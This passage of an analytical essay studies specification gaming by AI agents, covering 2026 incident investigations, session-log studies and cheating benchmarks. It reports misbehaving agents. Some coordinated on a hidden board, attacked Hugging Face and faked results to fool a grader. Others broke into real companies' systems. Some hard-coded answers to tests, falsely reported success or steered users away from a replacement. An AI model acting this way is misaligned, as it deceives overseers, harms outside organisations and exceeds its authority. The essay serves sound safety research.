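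Three sessions per version would not be enough for a single model. Even if the model did harm in all three sessions with the check and in none of the three without it, a one-sided exact test would give a p-value of 0.05. With 30 sessions per version, 9 harmful sessions with the check against 1 without it would give a p-value of about 0.006. This wouldn't be expensive, as running one model through ROGUE-AI's full set costs between $0.54 and $47. Automation could also help. In Anthropic's CHIVE pipeline, an AI investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments of this kind for each unexpected behaviour. It is harder to find incidents whose reports describe the check well enough to rebuild it.

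### What a report would have to include

Wang and colleagues list five facts that incident reports seldom include and that a faithful rebuild needs:

| Missing fact | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The model and its version | Models can behave very differently in the same situation, as in the Replit rebuild. |
| The system prompt | It may contain rules, or pressure to finish, that the user never saw. |
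| The agent software | It determines which tools the agent has and when it asks for permission. |
| The earlier conversation | It shows what the user asked for and what the agent had already tried. |
| The last tool output before the harmful action | It shows whether the agent had just seen a warning, an error or a failing check. |

Of the 51 claims that the five main models failed to reproduce, 11 depended on a product detail missing from the report, such as whether the interface displays images in the agent's replies.

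*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) had already proposed a similar list. The paper sorts possible causes into three groups: system factors such as training and the system prompt, contextual factors such as the task and tools, and cognitive errors such as misunderstanding an input. Investigators can use these groups to form hypotheses about an incident, and the list to identify the evidence needed to test them. ROGUE-AI can then test one of those hypotheses by experiment.

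Ezell and colleagues also separate what developers should publish from what they should keep for investigators, which Wang and colleagues' list doesn't do. The published report should give the exact model and system version, the tools involved, settings such as the random seed, and a redacted log. Developers should keep the complete logs, including the model's reasoning and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it. For serious incidents, they should also give investigators access to the version of the system that was involved.

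This division is sensible, because a full log may contain customers' data or a company's secrets. But Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default, and that some customers could arrange for no storage at all. When an agent deletes data, someone normally notices well within a month. A gamed test might go unnoticed for longer, and by the time someone finds it, the only copy of the session could be on the user's machine.

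Full records allow much more precise experiments. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) restored failed agent runs to their state before a chosen step, replaced one action and let the same agent continue. To account for chance, it subtracted the success rate from replaying the original action from the success rate with the replacement. Across 62 failures, the best of 13 diagnosing models raised the success rate by 51 percentage points. When one strong model could change only the last step, its score fell by 17 points. So the best place to intervene was often earlier in the run, in the part that public reports tend to leave out.

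Canale and Soulis worked in a simulated back office where every tool output could be reproduced exactly, but real incidents are harder to reproduce. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* says a rerun needs at least the full transcript and a snapshot of the file system, and warns that even these may not be enough if the agent used outside services. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes feeding recorded tool outputs to a new model so that the rerun doesn't contact those services. This works only as long as the new model makes only requests that the old one also made.

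Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ezell and colleagues ask for the check as a separate item. A complete log would usually contain it, but a short public report could include it with almost no extra work by giving the failing command's result before the damage and its result when run again afterwards.

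## Incidents in which agents were trying to pass a test

Rebuilding an incident reveals little about gaming unless we know what check the original agent was trying to pass. We know this for a handful of incidents from 2026, because the agents were taking tests run by the companies that built them, and investigators could read what the agents wrote before they acted. These were security tests, not customers' coding work. To measure what their models could do, OpenAI and Anthropic switched off the usual safeguards against hacking and told the models to break into practice targets. Some of the agents also broke into real systems belonging to other organisations.

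### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published its account of the larger incident on 26 August 2026. Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, published their own account the same day, after spending six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's technical report is 37 pages long and the outside researchers' report is 91.

The test was a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a specified flaw, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The instructions warn that a flag obtained any other way will not count. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't let anyone reach the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models.

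*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened after OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym in early July. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. Agents stuck on impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them left a request for help in a software service they all used. Others found it and replied. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

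On 10 July an agent found working login credentials exposed on the public internet for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents joined the attack that followed. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers and, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, downloaded four of its private code repositories. Around 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

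By then the agents had no need to attack anyone. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, which gave them the right answer to any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper online and concluded that the grader would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the grader did not do this, so an agent could have submitted its flag and received full marks. Many agents kept working on the attack for days after finding the right flag, in OpenAI's words "for no improvement on evaluation score".

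### Grading the attack

Questions 1 and 3 are easy to answer here. The agents were trying to satisfy a grader, and a flag obtained by cheating defeats the test's purpose, which is to measure whether a model can exploit a flaw.

Question 2 is hard to answer here. A flag worked out from the benchmark's own code would have satisfied the real grader, but Wijk and colleagues did not establish what the agents eventually submitted, and a large share of the runs stopped abruptly on 12 July. The attack on Hugging Face, which did the damage, did not satisfy any grader. The agents found no general way past the grader there or anywhere else during the period under investigation. Applied literally, the four-question test classifies the attack as evidence against gaming, even on the broad reading, because the attack did not remove the obstacle either.

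The test gives this bad result because it doesn't account for failed attempts. Where there is good evidence of what an agent was trying to do, it makes more sense to ask in question 2 whether the agent expected the action to help it satisfy the check. The attack is then a candidate for attempted gaming, and its grade depends on question 4.

The most direct evidence is the agents' reasoning from before they acted. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 had expressed interest in the grader's code, information about the grader or direct access to it, and 89 had expressed interest in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. It judged that understanding the grader was the main motive for about 60. OpenAI describes the motive as cheating "by finding the solutions online". Either motive would count as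 gaming, but interest in the grader is stronger evidence of it, since an agent looking for a solution might only want to learn how to do the task.

The spread of the behaviour across tasks points the same way. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. For any one task, that makes

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47,

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. This is close to a natural experiment, because agents with solvable tasks had the same tools and could have found the same board. It isn't a clean one, since hard tasks also keep agents busy for longer, and OpenAI found that agents that used more reasoning were more likely to end up on the board.

 

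The strongest evidence that the agents were trying to pass a test is their mistake about the grader. They kept working after they had the flag because they expected a second check, which was described in a paper they had read but wasn't part of their test. An agent that only wanted the answer would have stopped once it had the flag. The agents also worked hard to make their transcripts look honest. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contain a faked command result, though all the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small trials. In their reasoning, the agents described fooling the automated grader and very rarely mentioned hiding anything from people.

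This evidence doesn't depend on a confession made afterwards, so the attack can be graded "shown" as attempted gaming. A false belief about permission doesn't explain the attack, because agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." and went ahead. At least one other agent called the activity malicious and didn't take part. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

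Some agents had motives beyond passing their own tests. Of the 100 agents classified, 66 showed a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure, and 21 in helping other agents. Some risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn how the grader worked. One agent with a large budget left was urged to end its run for this purpose and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Wanting to pass its own test can't fully explain why an agent would give up its own score, although it was still helping others beat the same grader.

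### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. The company later found a fourth incident, from January, and published a much longer assessment in September. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in August. The testers in that incident had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

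In all four tests, the model had to break into a fictional company's system and find a flag. The prompt said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. No prompt specified which systems were in scope.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the system was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and used credentials leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database | Explained them away as part of a simulation |
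| Internal research model | Lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule, then broke into another organisation's system | Investigated, wrongly decided that it was in a replica of the internet, and stopped when it recognised a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, downloaded user data and deleted an account | Accepted that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
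| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its target unreachable, tried to quit, then broke into a third party's machine | Treated the machine as part of the exercise |

In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that reading and called the behaviour misaligned. It now thinks the models showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue, and were reckless, meaning willing to risk harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

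The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed the outputs from the incident, one at a time, to other copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated new evidence as real in about 1% of its steps. At one point it wrote that PyPI's defences against bots seemed like the real internet, but one step later it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated.

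Anthropic also reran the model from just before it settled on the PyPI plan. When Anthropic added signs that the system was real, the share of reruns in which the model said it was or might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model went ahead with the plan in about 45% of reruns with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the upload every time. So the model doesn't seem to have gone ahead because of its stated belief that it was in a simulation, and an honest mistake doesn't fully explain what it did.

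Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. It was assessing its own models, but it has given METR wide access to investigate the same incidents.

### Gaming or single-minded pursuit?

OpenAI's agents believed the grader would reject what they had done and looked for ways to deceive it. The Claude models were also trying to pass a test, but they were hacking to find the flag, as the task required, and strayed onto systems they had not been given. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5's basic plan, planting a package for the fictional company's staff to install, may even have been a legitimate solution to the exercise.

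These incidents are better described as wrong-target errors and excess authority. They are not gaming on the narrow reading, even if failed attempts count, because breaking into a stranger's database could not produce the flag and the models were not trying to get credit for work they hadn't done. Opus 4.7 is the clearest example. When Anthropic reran it with a notice on the target that access was not permitted, the share of reruns in which it touched the real system fell from about 69% to 23%. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the share to zero, while evidence that the company was real made almost no difference.

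The broad reading is better supported. If it is right, an agent under pressure to finish should do less harm once it has an easy way to stop. Anthropic tested this by giving the internal research model a command for ending a broken task without penalty. The model quit in every rerun that started from its discovery that the target was dead. When reruns started later, with the model already debating whether its surroundings were real, it quit within ten steps in only 40% of them. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times but was prevented by a fault in the test, so it is hard to say that this model put finishing ahead of everything else.

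Gaming and recklessness may still share a cause. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for milder cases in which the model recognised a constraint and justified bypassing it. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the justification was in effect that the tests wouldn't check, which is the reasoning behind specification gaming. Only 0.5% argued that the situation wasn't real. Anthropic says it is unclear how closely these mild cases relate to the incident, and it found no single root cause.

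Anthropic tested Claude models in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight production models carried out the attack, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. The simulation was much simpler than the real incident, but it provides some evidence that a habit of cheating on tests can extend to attacking outsiders.

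### What the investigators had that an outage report lacks

The person who lost a database usually writes the public postmortem, and even one as good as Grigorev's can leave the agent's motive unexamined. The investigators of the 2026 incidents were in a much better position to examine motive.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents | Typical postmortem of a coding-agent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
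| Who investigated | OpenAI and three outside researchers | Anthropic, with METR to follow | The user or company that suffered the loss |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with the models' full reasoning, and the message board | Full transcripts with reasoning, and access to the models' internal activity | Excerpts from a session, often with the agent's later explanation |
| The check | Explicit, and discussed at length by the agents | Explicit | Seldom stated |
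| Reruns of the model | Not possible for the main model, which OpenAI had locked away | Many, from chosen points in the transcripts | Rare |

The transcripts showed what the agents wrote about the grader before the attack, which questioning the agents afterwards could not have established. But the set of transcripts had to be nearly complete. On their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues worked with about 285 transcripts, which turned out to cover roughly 30% of the relevant activity. They didn't learn that agents had successfully faked command results until the third visit, when OpenAI supplied a larger set.

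OpenAI also chose the dates and agreed on the questions in advance. The investigation did not cover whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern or how it arose in training. The company could remove confidential details, although the researchers say that nothing important to their conclusions was lost except where they note it. They also acknowledge that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

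Most of the transcripts were far too long for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to search and summarise them. Its summaries often adopted the point of view of the agent they described. One did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The figure of 97 agents out of 100 comes from the same kind of analysis, and the researchers had no time to check the classifications in detail.

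Full transcripts can also mislead a careful reader. Anthropic had them in July and still took the models' talk of simulations at face value, which it now says it should not have done. Mythos 5's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions in the incident when given the reasoning, and about 50% when given only the messages, commands and results.

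Questioning the models later was even less reliable. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of samples that it had permission to access the real company's system. When asked who had given it permission and whether that covered a real company, it conceded every time that it had none. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told its reply was private, and in 13% otherwise. Lemkin and Crane each had a confession of this kind but no reruns, which might have shown how much it depended on the question.

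### Does an explicit score invite gaming?

These incidents may have little to do with ordinary coding. A benchmark has a score, a hidden answer and sometimes a published paper explaining how the grader works. The agents were also told to hack, and some had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's customers can buy. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production version of Codex, with its usual instructions, reduced attempts to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym to less than 1% of the original rate. Anthropic likewise considers the behaviour in its incidents unlikely in ordinary use. These differences are another reason not to treat the count of overreach in vendors' evaluations as a rate for customers' agents.

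Everyday coding work has checks too, such as test suites and "task complete" messages. Two of OpenAI's examples from training look much like everyday jobs. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. In the other, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp. The website gave it no way to set the timestamp, so it took control of the machine and changed the time. Both agents received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

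Anthropic also tested models on simulated jobs in software engineering, data engineering and running computer systems, none of which could be completed without probing or crossing a boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%, but Mythos 5.1 never did. Models can therefore behave this way without hacking instructions or a flag to find.

The reply shows that an agent can meet something like a grader at work, but not that the temptation is equally strong there. Most tests in a code repository can be passed honestly, whereas the agents on the message board mostly faced tasks that no model had solved. A coding agent can also usually end its turn by telling the user that it is stuck. OpenAI lists difficult tasks "without a safe exit" among the main causes of the Hugging Face incident, and the internal Claude model's readiness to quit when offered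 the chance suggests that being able to stop may matter as much to an agent's behavior as the score.

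## What session logs and cheating tests show that postmortems miss

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were stuck on tasks they could not pass without cheating. Incident reports can't show how often a coding agent at work meets a task like that, or how it responds, because nobody counts the sessions in which nothing was reported. Researchers can calculate rates from session logs and constructed tests, where the total number of sessions or test runs is known. They have analysed thousands of everyday coding sessions, most of which did no lasting damage, and have built tasks that let them count how often an agent cheats.

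### Ordinary sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses 20,574 coding-agent sessions from 1,639 repositories. The developers had either saved their chat histories in public projects or agreed to public logging. The sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026, and the agents used include Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex.

The study looks for pushback, meaning messages in which the developer corrects the agent or objects to what it did. It used a language model, GPT-5.4, to read each session as a whole, because a complaint may only make sense alongside an earlier instruction. The model recorded each apparent breakdown with quotations from the log. In a second pass, it discarded records that the quotations didn't support, which left 16,118 of 29,896. Two people checked 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% to be genuine.

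| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction. | 38.33% |
| It misread what the developer wanted. | 26.95% |
| It misreported the state of its own work. | 22.58% |
| It wrote faulty code. | 17.82% |
| It misdiagnosed the project. | 11.56% |
| It did more than the developer had asked. | 10.20% |
| It ran a malformed command. | 2.87% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several labels.

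Inaccurate self-reporting is the closest of these to specification gaming. Typically the agent says that a test, upload or deployment succeeded, and the developer replies that it didn't. If the developer was relying on the report as a check, the answer to the first three of the four questions is yes. The fourth, whether the agent made the claim because of the check, usually remains unanswered. In 48% of these episodes, GPT-5.4 could not determine the cause from the log.

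Very few episodes resembled the incidents that make the news. In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. In 8.44%, the damage was easy to reverse. The damage was hard to reverse in 11 episodes, or about one for every 1,900 sessions. In one of these, the agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted work that the developer had not yet saved to it. The count of 11 is rough because GPT-5.4 rated the severity of the episodes, and its ratings matched those of human experts in only 64% of a test sample.

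Public complaints overrepresent destruction compared with the session logs. Destructive operations appear in 24% of the GitHub complaints that Al Hasan and Biswas collected, while damage of any kind appears in under 9% of episodes in the logs. Inaccurate self-reports outnumber hard-to-reverse losses in the logs by about 330 to 1, though a developer who catches a false report can usually tell the agent to try again.

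Tang and colleagues also found that breakdowns became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, while inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of them. This doesn't establish that agents are becoming less honest, because the growth isn't statistically significant within code editors or command-line tools alone. Inaccurate self-reports are more common in command-line sessions, which are concentrated in the later months, so the changing mix of tools could explain much of the trend.

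### Gaming that the developer never notices

Tang and colleagues study only breakdowns that a developer objected to, and they acknowledge that this misses problems developers worked around silently. Their study would also miss an agent changing the expected answer in a test from 4 to 5 if the developer saw the suite pass and moved on.

The second pass tightens the restriction. In the first pass, GPT-5.4 had often flagged behaviour it considered inappropriate even though the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. The researchers treated these records as false positives, which makes sense in a study of what developers object to. But if GPT-5.4 spotted a gamed test that the developer had missed, that record should be among the 13,778 that the second pass discarded. Rereading those records would be an easy way to look for unnoticed gaming.

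Developers also reject a lot of code without discussing it. Tang and colleagues cite an analysis of about 6,000 command-line sessions in which only 44% of the agents' code survived into the final version. Some of the rest may have contained hard-coded answers that a developer found and replaced without telling the agent.

Session logs therefore recover many failures that did too little damage for anyone to publish, but they miss gaming that nobody noticed.

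### Tests that an agent can pass only by cheating

In a constructed test, researchers know what a cheat looks like before the agent starts, so nobody has to notice it by chance. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) reports that models cheated up to 76% of the time in Zhong and colleagues' *ImpossibleBench*, where a model can pass only by cheating.

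*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave the same kind of task to three newer Anthropic models. In half of the tasks, one test expected a wrong answer, and in the rest, the tests contradicted each other.

| Model | Impossible tasks passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 180 | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 180 | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 120 | 1.7% |

None of the models passed a task with contradictory tests, which no single special case can satisfy. On the tasks with one wrong answer, Sonnet 5.5 cheated 43% of the time. The 21.7% figure therefore depends partly on how Ghosh mixed the tasks. It also depends heavily on the instructions. When Ghosh added "Do not special-case tests to make them pass", Sonnet 5.5's cheats on a set of 60 tasks fell from 22 to 1.

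Ghosh collected 55 cheats, including those from further runs. In every one, the agent wrote code that special-cased the faulty test, for example by recognising its input and returning the answer needed to pass. In 16, the agent wrote the special case before running any tests. The number of earlier failed test runs was also no better than chance at distinguishing cheats from honest runs. An investigator who suspects gaming only after seeing a series of failed commands would miss many of these cases.

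The models rarely mentioned the special case during the task, and Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did not mention it in any of their 52 cheats. Ghosh then asked each agent for a final report on what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know. The agents disclosed the special case in all 55 reports.

This bears on how much an agent's confession is worth. A judging model that read only the final reports flagged all 55 cheats and 5 of 202 honest passes. Its flag therefore multiplies the odds of cheating by about

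(55/55) / (5/202) ≈ 40.

That is strong evidence, and much better than the confessions from Replit's agent and the PocketOS agent. Ghosh asked a neutral question at the end of an ordinary task, whereas Lemkin and Crane were questioning an agent about a disaster. However, the agents in the comparison group had succeeded honestly, so the comparison doesn't show how often an agent would confess to cheating after an honest mistake.

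Some shortcuts may leave no trace even in the finished code. In three runs, Sonnet 5.5 edited the faulty test so it would pass, ran the suite and then restored the test. Only the record of its commands shows the edit. A programmer might do the same to find out whether everything else works, so the edit alone doesn't prove bad faith, and only one of the three runs ended in a cheat.

Ghosh tested only single functions and models from one company, and wrote the logging software that the study relies on. The most important result here is that these agents cheat without mentioning it but disclose it when asked. Other researchers could easily check this on other models.

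### Tests that compare two results

Most real tasks can be completed honestly, so a pass doesn't show whether an agent gamed the tests. Researchers therefore also need ways to detect gaming on these tasks, such as measuring the gap that Zhao and colleagues found between results on visible and hidden tests.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests on every job. On jobs whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, the largest gap between visible and hidden results was 21 percentage points. On jobs over 25,000 lines it reached 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. The gap at the 90th percentile, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size. But size explains only about a fifth of the variation.

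Large jobs give an agent more opportunities to cheat and are also harder to do well, so the growing gap could come from cheating, difficulty or both. It does suggest that a passing test suite is least reliable on the long jobs that people increasingly give to agents. Letting the agents keep revising their programs didn't reliably close the gap.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues use three methods across their eight settings. The coding tasks contain an incorrect test, as in Ghosh's study. In other settings, they use a rule to identify cheating directly. For example, a sales agent has too few valid sales to meet its quota on the last day of the quarter, so it is gaming the specification if it records an invalid sale to reach the quota.

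The remaining method compares matched situations, as in the customer service setting described earlier. In another example, a model sorts a user's email and finds a colleague's message recommending a better AI email assistant. In the control version, the colleague recommends a replacement for the workplace chat assistant. The gaming rate is how much more often the model tells the user to ignore the message about its own replacement than the control message. This comes close to answering question 4, because little else differs between the two messages.

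Among the leading models in that study, xAI's Grok 4 gamed most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 gamed least. Forbidding the specific shortcut brought gaming close to zero in the sales setting but had a smaller effect on the coding tasks. In Ghosh's study, however, a one-sentence instruction nearly eliminated Sonnet 5.5's cheating, so the effect of an instruction seems to vary a lot between models and tasks.

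### Gray Swan's tracker

The security company Gray Swan published a wider comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It reports how often agents running on each of 20 models cheat to complete what the company calls ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) give some of the results.

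| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| SpaceX's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times, so a model gets at least 125 runs. At 125 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% would be a single run, and small differences near the top of the list mean little. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, and it makes any statement about how often "AI agents" cheat nearly meaningless without the model's name.

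The tracker covers more than specification gaming narrowly defined. According to Faisal, it includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in a cache (a store of reusable build files) shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

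This is one of the exceptions in which deleting data satisfies a check, because the deletion frees the space. It defeats the purpose if the cache is supposed to keep working for everyone. Whether it is gaming then depends on whether the agent knew the file was in use, which researchers running a test can look up in the transcript. At a company, the other team would probably write the postmortem, and it would describe a missing file and a lack of access controls.

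### Repairing simulated outages

*Incident-Arena* comes closest to the situations that postmortems describe. The benchmark has 20 tasks in which an agent must repair a broken service, such as a workplace chat system or an online shop, while simulated users keep sending traffic. The agent has an hour and can read logs and performance measurements.

Hidden checks then test whether the repair worked. One set measures speed and errors under continued traffic. The other restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and verifies whether the agent protected the data and stayed within its permitted scope. An agent can fail even if it makes the symptoms disappear. Ten models made 3,000 attempts, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 59% of its attempts.

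To look for gaming, the researchers had language models read the transcripts and give each attempt the suspicion score described earlier, in which 0.3 marks questionable behaviour and 0.85 an exploit, such as a deliberately temporary fix. Four judges scored the same 2,272 attempts:

| Judge | Any suspicion | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% |
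| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% |

The judges agreed fairly well on which attempts were more suspicious, but not on how suspicious an attempt must be to count. Their estimates for the wider category ran from 15% to 68%, so it isn't much use as a rate. The exploit figures are more consistent and suggest that clear gaming was uncommon, though some attempts are missing because a judge refused to score them.

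Repairs that didn't last were much more common than exploits. In 782 of the 3,000 attempts (26%), the agent's change was in place when the agent declared the job finished but did not survive a restart or the next trigger. Even the strictest judge found exploits in only 3.2% of the attempts that it and the other judges all reviewed. Most temporary repairs therefore look like poor engineering, and a company would probably record them that way. Without the restart, many of these repairs would have closed the incident, and the next outage would have looked like a new incident.

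A small side experiment helps explain the inaccurate self-reports in ordinary sessions. The researchers set up a fault that returned about once a second, so no repair could hold, and ran 17 attempts. In 11 of them, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault after a test write to the database happened to succeed before the fault came back. These agents had checked their work, but not for long enough. An engineer who saw only the false report might easily have called it a lie.

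An earlier version of the benchmark produced a much clearer case of gaming. The researchers had accidentally left out criteria that the agent needed in order to submit its work. Claude Opus 5 attacked the machine that did the grading instead of completing the task.

### How far the results carry over to real work

An October 2026 review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, offers a way to grade such experiments. For each study, three reviewers asked whether it measured the intended behaviour, whether it covered that behaviour's main forms, and whether the results would generalise beyond the experiment. They rated each answer as reasonable, in need of caution or insufficient.

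The reviewers graded reward hacking "weakly plausible", the middle of three grades for evidence in favour of a risk. The grade describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the risk. It rests on only the two studies mentioned earlier. In the 2025 study, reasoning models gamed a chess task. In the 2024 study, researchers trained models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks, and the models then rewrote their own reward in under 1% of cases. The reviewers accept that models can do these things but doubt whether the behaviour would appear as readily "under naturalistic conditions".

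The reviewers stopped adding studies in August 2025, so the grade doesn't cover the newer benchmarks. Those deserve a somewhat better grade for measurement, but they have improved less in how well they generalise to ordinary work. The sources that do best on one of these criteria tend to do worse on the other.

| Source | Does it isolate gaming? | How close is it to ordinary work? |
|---|---|---|
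| Tang and colleagues | No, since an agent can misreport its work by mistake. | Very close, though these developers chose to publish their sessions. |
| Ghosh | Yes, because an honest agent cannot pass. | Distant, since each task is one function with a planted fault. |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Mostly, and best where two versions differ in one detail. | Distant, since the jobs are short simulations. |
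| Zhao and colleagues | No, since poor programming also produces a gap. | Close in scale, but few people ask for an operating system kernel from scratch. |
| Gray Swan | Partly, since it also counts crossed boundaries. | Hard to judge, because the company keeps the test items private. |
| *Incident-Arena* | Only as well as the judging model does. | Fairly close, with realistic applications and traffic but planted faults. |

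The impossible tasks are reliable evidence of whether current models will game a coding check. They are a poor guide to how often models do so at work, because the researchers chose how often the opportunity arose. The session logs cover sessions from actual work but don't label gaming. Applying the cheating rate from the impossible tasks to those sessions would be a mistake.

### Why high test rates fit with few cases in postmortems

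Agents cheat much more when the checker is broken. Gomez tested eight models on nine programming problems whose checkers were defective, for instance because they rejected valid solutions. The models cheated in 85 of 360 attempts, or 23.6%. On nine comparable problems with sound checkers, the rate was close to zero. Agents will therefore cheat far more often on a benchmark made entirely of problems with defective checkers than in a workplace where most tests are correct.

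The 23.6% rate is probably too high for models in general, because Gomez dropped six other models that cheated too rarely in a first screening. It also counts every edit to a test file, even if the final program was correct. Some of those edits may have been reasonable repairs to a faulty test, although an agent should tell the user about them. Giving the agents a written policy against cheating and a tool for reporting broken tests reduced the rate to 5.3%.

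If agents rarely cheat on sound checks, then roughly

share of tasks gamed = share of tasks with a broken check × share of those that the agent games.

Suppose that 1% (an invented figure) of a million tasks have a check that an agent can't pass honestly. At Gomez's rate, agents would game about 2,360 of those 10,000 tasks. Suppose also that 0.1% of the gamed tasks do visible damage and that people publish 5% of damaging incidents, as in the earlier example of selection. Then about two gamed tasks would do visible damage, and most likely neither would appear in a public report.

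If each task counts as one session and hard-to-reverse damage occurs at the rate found in the session logs, 11 in 20,574, a million sessions would produce about 530 cases of such damage. Publishing 5% of them would give about 27 reports. Someone who read all the published reports would find those 27 cases and no gamed checks, although agents had gamed checks more than four times as often as they had caused hard-to-reverse damage.

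The example shows that cheating rates can be high while the public record is nearly empty, but it doesn't show that gaming is common. If only 0.01% of tasks had a broken check, agents would game about 24 tasks in a million, and the public record would look the same. Neither the 2.4% of GitHub complaints labelled as evasive repair nor the lack of gaming in postmortems shows whether gaming is common or this rare.

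The available evidence doesn't show how often agents in real use face a check they can't pass honestly. Researchers could estimate this from public session logs by restoring each project to its state at the time and looking for tests that contradict the request or each other. They could then run hidden tests on the code agents delivered in those sessions, including sessions where the developer didn't complain.
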